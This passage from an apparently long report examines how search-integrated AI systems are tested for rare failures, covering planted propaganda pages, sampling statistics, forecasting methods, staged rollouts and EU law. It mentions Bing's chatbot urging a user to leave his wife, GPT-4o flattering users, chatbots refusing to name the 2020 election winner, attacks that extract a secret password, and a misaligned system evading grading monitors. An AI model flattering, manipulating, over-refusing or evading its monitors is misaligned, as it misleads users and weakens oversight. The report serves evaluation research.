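Developers can train a model on the attacks they know, which raises the score without necessarily helping against others. An attacker with access to the finished product can also rewrite a page until it works and publish only that version. The 9% is an average over attacks that OpenAI already had, and it doesn't predict how well a page written specifically to defeat GPT-5.6 Sol would work.

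### The dispute over Russian propaganda sites

The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that present themselves as news outlets. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They wrote for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims.

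Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aims to influence AI models rather than human readers. Their evidence includes a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project had reached a similar view of the network's purpose a month earlier. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini included the network's content without disclosing its links to Russia.

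*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots cite these sites mainly because a question falls into a data void, not because the flood of articles has corrupted AI in general. It also criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it.

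In April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims (3 questions) | 96 | 0 |
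| NewsGuard's questions (5) | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories (5) | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that a successful flood would have produced citations for every type of question. But deliberate seeding would also work best where few other pages compete, as Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did. The pattern is good evidence that the network had not taken over well-covered subjects, but seeding may still have contributed to the citations on obscure ones.

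They accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think this one doesn't, because Pravda sites translate and repost pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. This argument is weak because a publisher with millions of articles will publish some that fall in data voids, even if it doesn't know where the voids are.

Data voids alone can't explain the results either. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other 6, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site in response to the same questions. How a product chooses its sources must therefore matter too. Only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to support it. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, despite never citing the network. Other websites or the model's memory could have caused those errors, so many of the false answers in this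 study may have little to do with Pravda.

The gap between 33% and 5% comes partly from how the prompts were worded. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) explains that NewsGuard's audits put each claim to a chatbot in three ways. One prompt asks neutrally, another assumes the claim is true, and the third imitates a propagandist who wants help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. The third kind is an adversarial query, so a rate that includes it is less relevant to someone who asks in good faith.

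Marchl and colleagues report the results for ordinary users' prompts separately. In April 2026, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to these prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. For instance, it confirmed the false claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying trying to cross the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site and an article from the Russian state outlet RT, which gave a figure of 45 deaths, not 450 a month. Three answers are too few to establish a trend, though NewsGuard describes a sharp increase from earlier audits. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that news reports exposing the Pravda sites may have pushed them up the search rankings, much as the BBC's coverage may have helped the hot dog story.

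*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, supports part of each explanation. Chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a difference that Lin and Blachez attribute largely to the sources available in each language. Reliable pages may be scarcer in Mandarin, but the Chinese government also publishes much of the content available in that language.

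A lack of good sources does less damage if the system admits that it doesn't know. NewsGuard found that chatbots' false answers on controversial news topics rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from about 26% to 35%. If chatbots would have answered the refused questions falsely at the same 26% rate, the end of refusals would explain about half of the overall increase.

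NPR's more recent test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compares AI answers with ordinary search results, which none of these audits did. Researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary results did. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than those pages, although Google's AI Overviews still debunked most of the stories.

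Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers gave useful context. Because the questions were rare, the results don't give an error rate for everyday searches. The failures still matter, since propaganda can lead people to search for claims they would otherwise never have heard of. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. As with the liver-test queries, other wordings may still bring up a bad summary.

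A developer could help settle the dispute by replaying the questions that produced false answers, with the Pravda sites removed from the search results. If the answers became correct, the network's pages were probably to blame. If other poor pages took their place, filling the data void would matter more than blocking the network. Something similar has already happened with Microsoft's Copilot. The Decoder reports that it stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, so its search could still find the same publisher's claims with the websites blocked.

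## What a finite test can show about rare failures

Even a test with realistic queries and web pages can include only a tiny part of what users will ask. The usual word for the size of that part is "coverage", which can mean either the share of query types that the test includes or the share of real use that the included types make up.

Suppose a search engine receives 1,000 kinds of query, and ten of them account for 60% of searches. A test of those ten covers 60% of use but only 1% of the kinds. It misses the other 990 kinds, which together make up 40% of searches.

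Random samples of logged queries tend to reflect actual use well, while sets that experts write to include many different harms cover more kinds of failure. OpenAI uses both, with replays of real conversations for common problems and targeted tests for rare but severe ones. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer can increase a replay's coverage by adding conversations, provided that the audit detects the failures in them.

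Coverage by kind also depends on how finely the tester divides the queries, because two wordings of one question can give very different results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models without search on 309 harmful requests and 25 plain rewordings of each. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the riskiest rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

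### Estimating how much of real use a test has missed

A tester can estimate coverage by use without a complete list of the kinds of query. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next query will be one the sample doesn't contain. It is the number of queries that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

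Suppose a sample of ten queries contains four identical requests for the weather, three identical requests for a football score, and three queries that appear once each. Three of the ten queries appear only once, so the estimate is that about 30% of future queries will be new. This works because a query removed at random from the sample is missing from the other nine only if it was one of those three, which happens three times in ten.

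However, a new query may belong to a kind the tester has already seen. Suppose the three queries that appear only once are "lft reference range", "normal liver blood test values" and "how tall is the Eiffel Tower". The first two are requests for the same information. If the tester sorts the sample by kind before counting, only the Eiffel Tower question appears once, and the estimate falls from 30% to 10%. The 15% of daily searches that Google reports as new may likewise include many new wordings of old questions.

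A familiar query can also become a new problem when the web changes. People could at any time have asked when Hulk Hogan died, but the question became a test of breaking news only on the day of his death. A tester who counted queries in a log would treat the question as already covered.

### The rule of three

Testers can estimate the failure rate directly from a random sample of real queries, without sorting the queries by kind. A test with no failures is harder to interpret, because the true rate could still be above zero.

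Let p be the share of real queries on which the system fails. A random query passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, find the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". After 2,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound is 0.15%, or about one in 670. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. A single failure in the 2,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.24%.

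After the 2024 launch, Google reported content violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. To show before a launch that a failure is at least that rare, a developer would need 21 million trials (3 × 7 million) without a failure. Software could run that many, but grading them by hand at five minutes each would take about 875 working years.

A failure that affects one query in 10 million has about a 9.5% probability of appearing at least once in a million trials (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). The table gives this probability for other failure rates.

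| True failure rate | Average number in a million trials | Chance of at least one in a million trials | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 7 million | 0.14 | 13% | 21 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 30 million |

The second row matches the limit that OpenAI gives for its replays. A million replays would very probably contain such a failure, but measuring its rate is harder than finding it. If a tester counts five cases in a million replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 per million.

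When a failure is rare enough, an ordinary test cannot show how rare it is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a test will almost always produce zero failures whether the probability is one in 10 billion or one in 100 billion billion.

Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of takes even more cases. Before Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, they calculated how common a new kind of misconduct would have to be for the audit to find it. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would always notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they accepted a 5% total risk of missing any. The threshold was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 answers. The audit found no new kinds.

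If the failure is known and the grader is perfect, the rule of three gives a much lower limit of one in 233,000 from the same number of answers. The threshold of one in 35,000 also depends on the audit detecting everything that appears ten times, and the calculator-hacking result is the only evidence that it does.

All these figures apply only to queries like the ones in the sample. Suppose one in 10,000 queries after launch is of a kind that never appeared in the old logs, and the system fails on every query of that kind. The failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, even if the developer ran 21 million trials without a failure. With search, a query that passed in March can also fail in April if the system retrieves a joke published since then and treats it as fact.

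The trials must also be independent. Twenty-one million rewordings of ten questions can't establish a failure rate for search as a whole, though they could show a lot about those ten questions.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

The rule of three assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, which is a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. A million answers will contain about 10 bad ones, and the grader will wrongly flag about 1,000 good ones. Even if it catches every bad answer, only about 1% of the flagged answers will be real failures.

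Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much unless the tester knows their rate very precisely. If the grader's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.11%, a million answers could produce 900 to 1,100 false alarms. That range of 200 is 20 times the number of real failures.

A better solution is to have people check the flagged answers. At five minutes each, 1,010 answers would take one person about two weeks. A second grading model could reduce the work, but it may wrongly flag many of the same answers.

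Human review of flagged answers can't recover the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a test with no flagged answers gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. Measuring the share it catches is difficult, because people would have to read about 200,000 unflagged answers to find one missed failure. They can mix in known bad answers and count how many the grader flags, but this works only for kinds of failure they already know about. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that evade a grading model.

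A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic for factual errors. Xie and colleagues' model graders agreed with people on only 84% of verdicts, so a fully automated test of factual accuracy probably can't measure error rates close to one in 1,000, let alone one in a million.

### Testing risky queries more often

A tester who knows which queries are likely to cause failures can test more of them and correct for the oversampling afterward. The simplest version is stratified sampling, which divides the queries into groups, tests each group separately and weights each result by the group's share of real use. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays use it to find rarer failures.

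Suppose questions about drug doses make up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 queries would contain about ten. A tester could instead sample 10,000 dose queries and 10,000 others. If 100 of the dose queries fail, their failure rate is 1%, and they contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the overall failure rate.

This measures the failure rate on dose queries well, but not the overall rate. Even if none of the other 10,000 queries fail, by the rule of three the failure rate on non-dose queries could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times what the dose queries contribute to the overall rate. The tester has to assume that few failures occur outside the group that seemed risky.

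Importance sampling extends the idea from a few groups to individual queries. Let P(z) be the probability of query z in real use and Q(z) its probability in the test. Let f(z) be 1 if the system fails on z and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from N test queries is

(1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

The ratio P/Q gives less weight to failures on queries that the test includes too often. In the example, half of the 20,000 test queries are about doses, so each dose failure has a weight of about 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 100 failures add up to 0.2, and dividing by 20,000 gives 1 in 100,000 again. A failure on any other query has a weight of about 2, so a single one would raise the estimate from 1 to 11 in 100,000.

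Q must also give some chance of selection to every query that could fail. If it leaves out a kind of failure, the estimate will be too low no matter how many queries the tester runs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method can reduce the number of answers needed when failures are concentrated. Ordinary random sampling needs about 10 million answers to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10%. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

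The software starts with random versions of a problem and repeatedly shifts the sampling toward values that have produced failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than random sampling for the same precision. It also revealed differences between models that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

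Kim and colleagues' method is much harder to apply to search queries. They knew every possible version of their problems, how likely each was, and the right answer, but nobody has such a list for search. Their software also uses the failures it finds to adjust its sampling, so it has no basis for adjusting if the first samples contain none.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the queries. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by how probable it was under the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the developer could use it on a commercial product. The method also estimates the risk for only one query at a time,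 and the tester still has to choose the queries.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. If one answer in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the probability of passing all three is one in 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too much computation.

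Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. They generated the prompts from random numbers and caution that the results do not estimate how often the behavior would occur in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward failure. Answer length is such a score, but an answer that names the wrong capital may have no earlier stage that a tester could detect.

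Red-teaming also concentrates on risky queries, but testers usually can't reweight its results this way because they know neither Q nor P. A prompt that makes the system fail might occur once in 1,000 queries or once in a trillion, so finding it proves only that the failure is possible.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger set of queries. Their research, done mostly at Anthropic, relies on a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a random answer to that query shows the behavior in question. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is about 0.001.

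Testing one answer per query reveals very little about these probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. Since 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ is about 0.02, the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behavior about one time in 50.

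Jones and colleagues do this with a straight line. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a higher score, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S = 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability.

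The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the position and β the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε for tiny ε. So S(x) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β), and log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

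The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues support that choice mainly by analogy with the regular decline in a model's errors during training, so the experiments matter more than the theory.

### How well the forecasts work

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the highest scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors, which they report in powers of ten, into factors.

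| What they forecast | Typical error, line through highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | factor of 19 | factor of 333 |

The method is clearly better than the baseline, but an error by a factor of 47 is large. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because a low forecast makes a system look safer than it is.

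In most of this work, the "behavior" was one exact sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could calculate without generating many answers. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking for the keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts in this test were typically off by only a factor of 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce the behavior in more than half of its answers.

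Later tests have given conflicting results about how reliable the method is. Angell and colleagues got accurate forecasts when they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. That was an easy test, since the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. Splitting the requests at random also made it easier, because rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both sets.

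Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried a harder case. They took real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some of the larger sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

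For one small model, the forecast of offensive openings was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. Forecasts of several other measures, such as answer length, also tended to be too high. A developer therefore can't correct all the forecasts by multiplying them by the same number.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line must stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. In an experiment they designed to break the second condition, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, so the line usually describes only the weaker ones. A set of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one strong attack.

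They solve this by training the model until its rare failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a leading commercial model.

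None of these studies involved web search, where the second condition looks especially hard to meet. A query about a well-covered subject may have almost no chance of a false answer, while one whose only source is a satirical article may get a false answer nearly every time. Results on the first kind of query don't predict results on the second, so extrapolating from a thousand ordinary questions about food wouldn't have predicted the advice to eat rocks. The method seems better suited to failures that build up gradually, such as a model becoming more willing to comply as requests become more persuasive.

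### Frequency and severity

A failure rate also depends on how bad an answer must be to count as a failure. Eshra and colleagues give each answer a severity score and estimate the probability that the score reaches a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the rate even if the system stays the same. A search-integrated language model might make some error in 1 in 20 answers, a medically important error in 1 in 10,000, and a life-threatening error in 1 in 10 million.

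Developers learn almost nothing about rare, severe errors from a test that counts every error equally. If a new version halves the number of wrong dates and doubles the number of fatal drug doses, its overall error rate will improve, because wrong dates are far more common. To detect the change, a developer has to grade severity as well as correctness, and use targeted tests for failures too rare to appear in a random sample.

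Severity also determines how much a very low failure rate matters. If 13.7% of Google's daily searches show an overview, a failure that occurs in one in 10 million overviews would happen about 190 times a day, even though a test of a million overviews would probably miss it. That may be tolerable if the failure is a wrong release date for a film, but a dangerous drug dose could kill people before anyone at the company notices.

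## Deciding to release: gradual rollout and legal duties

No test can show that a search-integrated language model will never give a dangerous answer, so a company that releases one always accepts some risk. The company can still choose how many people can use the model at first, when to halt the rollout, and which questions the model should not answer. European law now restricts some of these choices.

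### The argument for correcting a system in use

Soon after the troubled launch of AI Overviews in 2024, Liz Reid told Google's staff that the company shouldn't "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". Goodwin, in *Head of Google Search*, quotes her remarks from a report by CNBC. The argument behind them has four premises:

1. People will ask questions that no tester thought of, and some failures are too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.
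2. These failures come to light once many people use the system.
3. The company can then correct them before they do much harm.
4. Waiting also has a cost, because people go without a useful product.

A company should therefore test extensively, release the system and fix what goes wrong. Reid said Google should do the testing, "but we won't always find everything and that just means that we respond". She told staff that more red-teaming would always be necessary and that Google should take risks thoughtfully but act with urgency. She also told them to report problems of any size.

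Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had made a similar case in February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot behaved strangely in a long conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

Testing can't find every rare failure, and it is doubtful that companies correct failures quickly. On January 20, 2026, an AI Overview stated that a German publisher, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, was known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. According to the judgment in the lawsuit that followed, LG München I (2026), the publisher complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the publisher resubmitted the complaint through an online form. On February 10, a search still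 brought up a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

Google's overviews later changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Most complaints never reach a court, so this one may have gone unusually badly. But the fault lasted more than a week even though the victim had reported it twice. Google also removed some overviews about liver tests, but that correction was incomplete too, because reworded queries still brought them up.

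### Objections to the argument

The argument covers only failures that testers could not reasonably have found, but Platformer pointed out that some of the early failures were on common questions. If a kind of question makes up one in 1,000 searches, a random sample of 2,000 searches has an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the system fails on such a question after release, the cause is probably weak testing rather than an unforeseeable query.

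The argument also sets no minimum standard. Testing is never complete, so a company could use the same four premises to defend releasing a system whether it fails once in a billion answers or once in ten. The premises support release only if the company has already gathered evidence that the remaining failures are rare and mild enough.

A rollout can also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. Google's users can't turn AI Overviews off, and few of those who saw the early errors had agreed to help find them. Search companies have long tested new rankings on users without telling them, but a bad ranking seldom exposes users to advice like eating rocks, which appeared in an AI Overview. Asking for volunteers solves the problem of consent for users, but not for third parties such as the German publisher, which was harmed by a product it had never chosen to use.

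Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a small release better than a broad one. Suppose a fault affects one overview in 7 million. If 13.7% of Google's searches show an overview, Google shows about 1.9 billion overviews a day. The fault would then occur about 270 times a day in a full release and about 2.7 times a day in a release to 1% of traffic.

Now suppose Google notices the fault after 20 cases and needs one more day to fix it. With a full release, Google would notice the fault in under two hours, but 270 more people would get the bad answer during the repair, for a total of about 290. With the 1% release, Google would notice it after about a week, and about 23 people would get the bad answer in all. Waiting the week would avoid more than 90% of the harm, which seems worthwhile for almost any search feature.

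A small release is less useful for finding failures that publicity triggers. The question about eating rocks, for example, spread only after the broad launch. A company therefore has to expect a new burst of strange and hostile queries when it widens access, even if the earlier stages went well.

### Staged rollout as a test

A staged rollout usually begins with volunteers. They know the feature is experimental and tend to report faults, but they are often enthusiasts who write longer and more careful queries than other people. The next stage uses a small random share of ordinary traffic, which removes this bias.

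Random selection also lets the company compare people who get the feature with similar people who don't. Suppose one answer in 10,000 normally draws a complaint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the company needs about 235,000 answers in each group. A 1% trial of AI Overviews would produce that many in about 20 minutes.

It is hard to find a metric that tracks whether answers are true. Users don't report errors they haven't noticed, so a false answer can look like a success. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its usual tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The model turned out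 to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. The user trial didn't reveal this problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

Before the trial begins, a company should also write down a stopping rule, meaning a result that will halt the rollout. Suppose it will accept one serious failure in a million answers and plans to examine 5 million. At that rate it expects five failures, so it decides to stop if it finds ten. A system that just meets the standard would trigger the rule about 3% of the time, while one that fails three times as often would trigger it 93% of the time.

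These figures assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the chance of stopping the worse system falls from 93% to 22%. A trial on live traffic produces far more answers than a laboratory test, but someone still has to identify the failures among them.

Rollback means returning users to the previous version. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. In February 2024, Google removed image generation from Gemini after it often refused to make pictures of white people. Rollback is particularly easy for AI Overviews because the ordinary links are still there. Rollback protects later users but can't help anyone who has already acted on a bad answer, so a company should release more slowly where a single answer could cause serious injury.

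### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft opened its chatbot version of Bing on February 7, 2023, to people who joined a waiting list. The chatbot could search the web, but it soon gave odd answers. When one user asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film, it argued with the user about whether the year was 2022 or 2023 and accused them of behaving badly. In a two-hour conversation with Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

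Microsoft published its own account on February 15 as *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. People in 169 countries had tried the preview, and 71% of their ratings of the AI answers were positive. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft said this happened because long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes imitated the tone of the person writing to it.

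Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It raised the limits to six and 60 within the week. The limits quickly reduced the problem but also prevented useful long conversations.

Scott's claim that this fault could not have been found in the lab is hard to accept, because testers could have found it by continuing to talk. A 15-question conversation is not expensive or difficult to simulate. Microsoft learned from the preview that people wanted such conversations. It had not fully anticipated that they would use a search engine's chatbot for entertainment. Once Microsoft knew the query distribution from the release, it could have reproduced the failure without involving any more users.

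The 71% approval figure also gave little warning of the failures in long conversations, because most people had short, satisfactory ones. If Microsoft had reported ratings by conversation length, the fault would probably have been easier to see.

Google released AI Mode in more stages. In March 2025 it began offering the feature to volunteers in Search Labs, with paying subscribers first. In early May it dropped the waiting list for volunteers in the United States and announced a trial with a small percentage of other American users. It opened the feature to everyone in the country on May 20, and to many other countries over the following months.

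This order was more cautious than Microsoft's, although Google went from the first volunteers to the whole United States in only 11 weeks. Google's announcements described what early users liked but gave no error rate that would have stopped the next stage. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether Google used the stages as tests or simply as a schedule.

### Leaving some questions unanswered

A company can also release a system for some kinds of query and not others. Google restricted AI Overviews on several kinds of query after the 2024 launch. That year it also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections. In June 2024, WIRED reported that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. Blocking election questions prevented false answers about voting, but it also kept users from getting a settled fact that anyone could find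 with an ordinary search.

Blocking answers on a topic can withhold many good ones even when the danger is real. Suppose a system gives a million answers a day about drug doses and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A filter that blocks 95% of drug-dose questions would prevent 950 dangerous answers and withhold about 949,000 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the danger is and on what people would do instead. On a search page, they still have the links, which may lead to a hospital's website or to a worse answer on a forum, while in a chatbot they may get nothing.

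The remaining 5% of questions would still produce about 50 dangerous answers a day if the model failed on them at the same rate. It could well fail more often, since unusual wording that gets past the filter may also be harder for the model to interpret. A filter can miss abbreviations, other languages and follow-up questions that never name the subject. Queries can also reach another product, as the liver-test questions did in AI Mode.

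Testers should therefore write queries that fall just inside and just outside the restricted subject, and measure how many risky queries the filter lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks. The boundary is harder to draw for damaging claims about companies. A search for a company's name and "scam" could lead to a defamatory answer, but sensible people also run that search before paying an unfamiliar seller.

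### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing have had this status since April 2023.

Article 34 requires these services to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year. They must also do so before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

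The law lists the risks companies must consider: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. Companies must consider how severe and how likely each risk is. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and lists testing and adapting their algorithms among the possible measures. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

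The law does not set a maximum error rate, a test method or a number of queries. It also does not define "critical impact", so each company first decides for itself whether a new feature requires an assessment. The Commission can challenge that decision. In April 2024, it opened proceedings against TikTok after the company launched a rewards program in France and Spain without a prior risk assessment. TikTok suspended the program within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

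In May 2024, the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including false statements by the model and content that could mislead voters. Such documents could reveal much more about a company's tests than its public statements do. Article 34 requires companies to keep the supporting documents for each assessment for at least three years, which gives them a reason to record how they chose their test queries and what failed.

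### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

OpenAI will soon have the same duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, published on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties within four months of being notified, "i.e. by January 2027". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, puts the maximum fine for violations at 6% of global annual revenue.

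People disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, citing a Politico report, describes the narrow reading, under which the law should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election but may not apply when the person then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for. Before the designation, a critic named Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers, even when those answers draw on a search.

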